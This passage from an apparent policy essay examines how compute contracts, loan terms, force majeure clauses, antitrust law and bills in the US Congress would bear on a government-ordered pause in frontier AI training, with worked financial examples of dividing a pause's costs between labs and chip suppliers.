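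Such a limit could leave a lab paying for chips it isn't allowed to use. Suppose a lab has 10 units of compute and has signed contracts that will quadruple the total each year, to 160 units after two years. If the law only lets it double the compute it uses each year, it can use 40 units by then but must pay for all 160.

A limit that applied only to new contracts would avoid this, but it would work slowly because labs have already ordered much of the capacity due in 2027 and 2028. A limit on training could start at once and would let labs use their other chips to serve customers. But a training limit would be harder to check, since the same chips can both train models and serve customers.

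Even a well-enforced limit on chips might not slow AI much. If better methods tripled each chip's productivity in a year, a lab that only doubled its chips could still do six times as much work.

The way the limit was set would also affect which labs got ahead. If every lab could double its compute, a leader with 40 units and a follower with 10 would move to 80 and 20, and the gap between them would double. A fixed ceiling for all labs would let the follower catch up, but the leader would oppose it more strongly.

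The nearest precedent is an American export rule of January 2025, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could import. Large cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build abroad if they met security standards and kept most of their AI computing power in the United States and closely allied countries. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was scrapping the rule. The rule governed where chips went and did not cap growth inside the United States.

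American voters have since imposed cruder limits. In November 2026 they approved dozens of local measures to scale back or restrict AI infrastructure, according to Deutscher. These measures can stop a particular project, but the developer can often build elsewhere. They also restrict servers used for ordinary chatbots as much as those used for dangerous training runs.

### A clause that suspends payments during a pause

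If a government ordered Anthropic to stop using all its chips for 90 days, Anthropic could still owe its suppliers about $17 billion for that time. A pause clause would settle in advance how much of such a bill the lab has to pay. One version is

payment = M × (1 − u × w)

where M is the normal minimum for the period, u the share of the capacity that the order makes unusable and w the share of the bill for that capacity that the lab is excused from paying. If an order stopped training but the lab could use 80% of its chips for customers and safety research, u would be 0.2. With w at 0.5, the lab would still pay 90% of its normal bill.

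This example assumes the most expensive kind of pause, in which the law forbids any use of the chips for three months. A lab has a five-year contract at $100 million a month, and the pause comes after two years. In a normal quarter, the supplier collects $300 million, spends $30 million on power and staff, and pays its lenders $225 million, which leaves it $45 million. During the three-month pause, its power and staff costs fall to $15 million.

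| | Payments still due | Payments deferred, contract extended by three months | Cost split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lab pays during the pause** | $300 million | Nothing | $150 million |
| **Supplier's cash after running costs and loan payments** | $60 million left | $240 million short | $90 million short |
| **Lab's final loss** | $300 million | $128 million | $150 million |
| **Supplier's final loss** | None (it gains $15 million) | $157 million | $135 million |

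If the lab defers its payments, it makes them at the end of the contract and gets three more months of use in return. The chips are five years old by then, and the example assumes that similar ones rent for 40% of the contract price, so the lab pays $300 million for compute worth $120 million. The extra $180 million, due in three years, is equivalent to $128 million today at a 12% cost of capital.

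The pause wastes $300 million worth of compute and saves $15 million in running costs, so the lab and supplier together lose $285 million in every case. The clause affects only how they divide that loss.

If payments are still due during a pause, the lab bears the whole loss and has a strong reason to oppose the pause or play down evidence that might lead to one. Under either of the other arrangements, the supplier bears about half the loss, so it also has a reason to lobby against the pause.

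The supplier could recover some of its loss by renting out the idle chips. At half price it would collect $150 million. But if the new customer were a lab that the order didn't cover, the pause would only move the training to another company. The clause could therefore limit these rentals to work that the order would have allowed, such as weather forecasting.

A lab that had booked more chips than it needed, for example because its customers had left, might also be tempted to use a pause clause to avoid paying for them. To prevent this, the clause should take effect only when a government issues a binding order to stop, and the lab should keep paying part of the bill.

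### Why the supplier's lenders must agree

The supplier in the example can't make its loan payment from the lab's rent if the lab defers the rent or pays only half of it. Because the lab's contract usually secures the loan, the supplier normally can't reduce the rent without its lenders' consent. If it did, the lenders could declare a default and take over the chips and the contract.

The lenders could instead let the supplier skip a payment. Two years into a five-year loan at 6% interest, the supplier would still owe about $2.45 billion, so skipping one quarterly payment would add $37 million of interest to the debt. If the loan were also extended by three months, the remaining payments would rise from $225 million to about $228 million each.

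The lenders eventually get their money with interest, but they rely for longer on chips that are losing value. The supplier's coverage ratio also falls, from 1.20 before the pause to 1.18 after it. If the loan requires a ratio of at least 1.20, the supplier breaks a covenant even though the lab is paying in full again.

Guarantees could cause further trouble. Broadcom's guarantee to the first TPU vehicle's lenders covers a default by Anthropic, but if the contract lawfully suspends a payment, non-payment might not count as a default. Unless the companies had settled this beforehand, noteholders could have to wait for rent, unable to claim on the guarantee.

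A pause is much easier to plan for in a new loan. The supplier could borrow an extra $240 million and keep it in reserve to cover three months without rent. If it paid 6% interest on that money and earned 4% by investing it, the reserve would cost $4.8 million a year, only 0.4% of the lab's yearly rent. The supplier would still bear its share of the loss if a pause came, and a longer pause would need a larger reserve. But the low cost suggests that labs and suppliers could afford to plan for a short pause.

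If a law suspended compute payments, suppliers might need government support. When a pandemic relief law let millions of American homeowners postpone their mortgage payments in March 2020, the companies that collected the payments still had to pay bondholders, and the government had not planned for the shortfall. Within a month, the government agency Ginnie Mae offered those companies loans to cover it, and the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac limited the companies' advances to four months of payments.

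### Force majeure and change of law

Many contracts already have a force majeure clause, which typically excuses a company from meeting its obligations while a war, natural disaster, strike or government order prevents it from doing so. If the event lasts long enough, often several months, one or both sides may be able to end the contract.

These clauses usually help suppliers more than customers, because many explicitly keep the duty to pay in force. A government order might stop a lab from using its chips, but it wouldn't normally stop the lab from transferring money. Equipment leases can be stricter. Many contain a "hell or high water" clause, under which the customer, once it has accepted the machines, must pay the rent whatever happens.

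Restaurants and shops tested such clauses in 2020. Hitz Restaurant Group's lease had a broad force majeure clause that mentioned government action. A bankruptcy court in Illinois let the company pay only a quarter of its rent while the state banned indoor dining, because it could still use about a quarter of the space for takeaway meals. But a federal court in New York held that Gap still owed rent on Manhattan premises it had closed during the pandemic. In a pause, billions of dollars could therefore depend on the exact wording of a compute contract.

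Without a suitable clause, a lab could argue that the order had frustrated the purpose of the contract. American courts accept this argument only if the event destroys nearly all of the contract's value to the buyer. A ban on training would probably not be enough if the lab could still use the same chips to serve customers. For example, Anthropic could still run its other models when the government ordered it to suspend two in June 2026.

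A change-of-law clause sets out what happens if new rules make a contract more expensive or illegal to perform. Such clauses are common in agreements to build power plants or buy electricity. They may let the supplier raise its price, or require the two companies to renegotiate. They may not help a lab, because they may cover the supplier's extra costs but not the compute the lab can no longer use.

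It isn't clear whether any published compute contract covers a legally required pause. The exits that analysts found in Anthropic's contracts depend on other events, such as a supplier's breach. A rule about government orders might be in a standard clause the analysts had no reason to discuss, or in a passage that companies removed before publication.

### Antitrust law

Labs might try to agree on a pause without a government order, but this is risky under American antitrust law because a pause could look like an agreement between competitors to restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually condemn such agreements without considering the competitors' reasons.

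Even if a court agreed to weigh the reasons, it might reject safety as a defence. In a case about engineers who refused to compete on price, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is so great. But a lab that wrongly expected leniency could face years of litigation and triple damages.

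The legal risk is fairly low for a lab that decides by itself to pause and highest for a formal agreement among labs. Felstead also considers a scheme in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can tell them all to pause. He finds this easier to defend but still risky, because one lab's failed test would restrict another lab's output. The promises, checks and penalties that make a pause reliable also help prove that the labs made an agreement.

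Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini are now trying to prove something similar in court. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on 18 September 2026, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They claim that the companies reduced the value of their subscriptions by agreeing to slow down. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly welcomed Amodei's essay the day he published it. They also cite the July statement by employees of leading labs.

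Public agreement with an essay seems weak evidence of a binding deal, especially when the essay asks for government support. The subscribers accept that a lab may slow down on its own, and that labs may ask Congress for rules or an exemption. Their case would be stronger if they found private promises about training runs or release dates.

In an essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that labs needn't wait for an exemption to start work. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Even if labs got the waiver, permission to talk about safety might not protect an agreement to stop training.

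A pause clause carries less antitrust risk if each lab negotiates its own with a supplier and only a government order can trigger it. The risk returns if labs use a shared supplier to pass promises to one another. In 2015, a US appeals court held that Apple had used its separate contracts with book publishers to organise this kind of conspiracy among them. Google's contracts with Anthropic would need particular care, because a private deal to limit training would be an agreement between two competing labs.

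Felstead preferred a law that would require labs to stop when their models cross a defined threshold. A lab that obeys such a law isn't conspiring with anyone. He thought Congress was unlikely to pass one soon, and suggested that regulators could meanwhile publish guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation they consider acceptable.

### The bills in Congress

Felstead wrote in June that he saw no sign of such a law. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate frontier models, but none had become law.

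| Bill | Status on 4 December 2026 | What the government could require |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE AI Act** | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House | Government testing, binding safety standards, limits on growth and emergency halts |
| **MONITOR Act** | Introduced in the Senate by Adam Schiff, a Democrat, on 3 December | Approval before a company releases an advanced model |
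| **FRONTIER Act** | Revised version from Lori Trahan, a House Democrat | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |

MONITOR, FRONTIER and the SAFE AI Act would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent organisations for testing, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

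The SAFE AI Act would do the most to enable coordination. Its sponsors say in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that it would include emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Such an order could trigger a pause clause in a compute contract. Without that clause, or a law covering the payments, a lab would still owe what its contracts required.

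MONITOR would probably have less effect on compute payments, because a lab waiting for approval can't sell its new model but can still use its chips for older models and research. Schiff's announcement described the bill as oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI development.

The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the original, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised bill, but Trahan is still talking to him.

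Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by the time the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Trump rejected calls for regulation in September and could veto a bill. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after enactment. If it became law in June 2027, its limits on growth might not start until December 2028, when labs would already have much of the capacity they are now ordering.

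### Objections

When a lab gives up capacity, a competitor may take it, as Microsoft did when OpenAI gave up capacity at Abilene. The best solution is to apply the restriction to the chips as well as the lab, so that the supplier can't rent them to anyone else for the forbidden work. A law covering every lab above a certain size would also remove most of the advantage a lab could gain by continuing that work while others stopped.

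Foreign labs are a harder problem, since an American order doesn't bind a Chinese lab that trains on Chinese chips at home. If Chinese labs kept working at the same speed, a three-month pause could cut America's roughly six-month lead in cyber skills by about half. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks an agreement with China, and the two countries have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A short pause may be acceptable without Chinese cooperation, but a long one would be much harder to justify.

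Suppliers have little reason to enforce a slowdown, because they earn more when labs grow. They would lose business if an AI disaster led governments to shut labs down, but a chip maker may not give much weight to a risk it shares with the whole industry. Lawmakers should therefore ask suppliers to do things that are easy to check, such as reporting sales, and leave safety judgements to people with no financial stake in them.

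Contracts that labs have already signed are difficult to change, and some of Anthropic's run until 2045. But Anthropic and SpaceX substantially changed theirs within five months, and in early November about a quarter of Anthropic's commitments were still conditional or easy to end. Companies could add pause clauses when they settle the remaining conditions, expand contracts or refinance loans.

A government can also change existing contracts by law. In 1934 the US Supreme Court upheld a Minnesota law that gave homeowners more time to save their homes from foreclosure during the Depression, as long as they paid lenders a reasonable rent. The constitutional ban on laws that impair contracts applies to the states, not Congress, but suppliers could still sue the federal government for compensation. A law that temporarily deferred the debt and required partial payment would be easier to defend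 than one that cancelled it.

The most troubling objection is that people could abuse this much control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that compute governance could threaten privacy and concentrate power. A president could use a halting order to punish a lab that refused a government contract, and a cloud company could use a safety condition to hold back a competitor. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf doubts that the AI industry should regulate itself and points out that Amodei proposed a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race.

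Strict limits on each power would reduce the danger. The law could specify what evidence justifies a halt, make a halt order expire after 90 days unless a court renews it, and give the lab a quick appeal. It could also require that the supplier that reports a contract, the auditor who tests the model and the official who orders a halt be independent of one another. These checks would slow the government down in a real emergency, so a reasonable law might let officials act at once but require them to defend the order in court within days.
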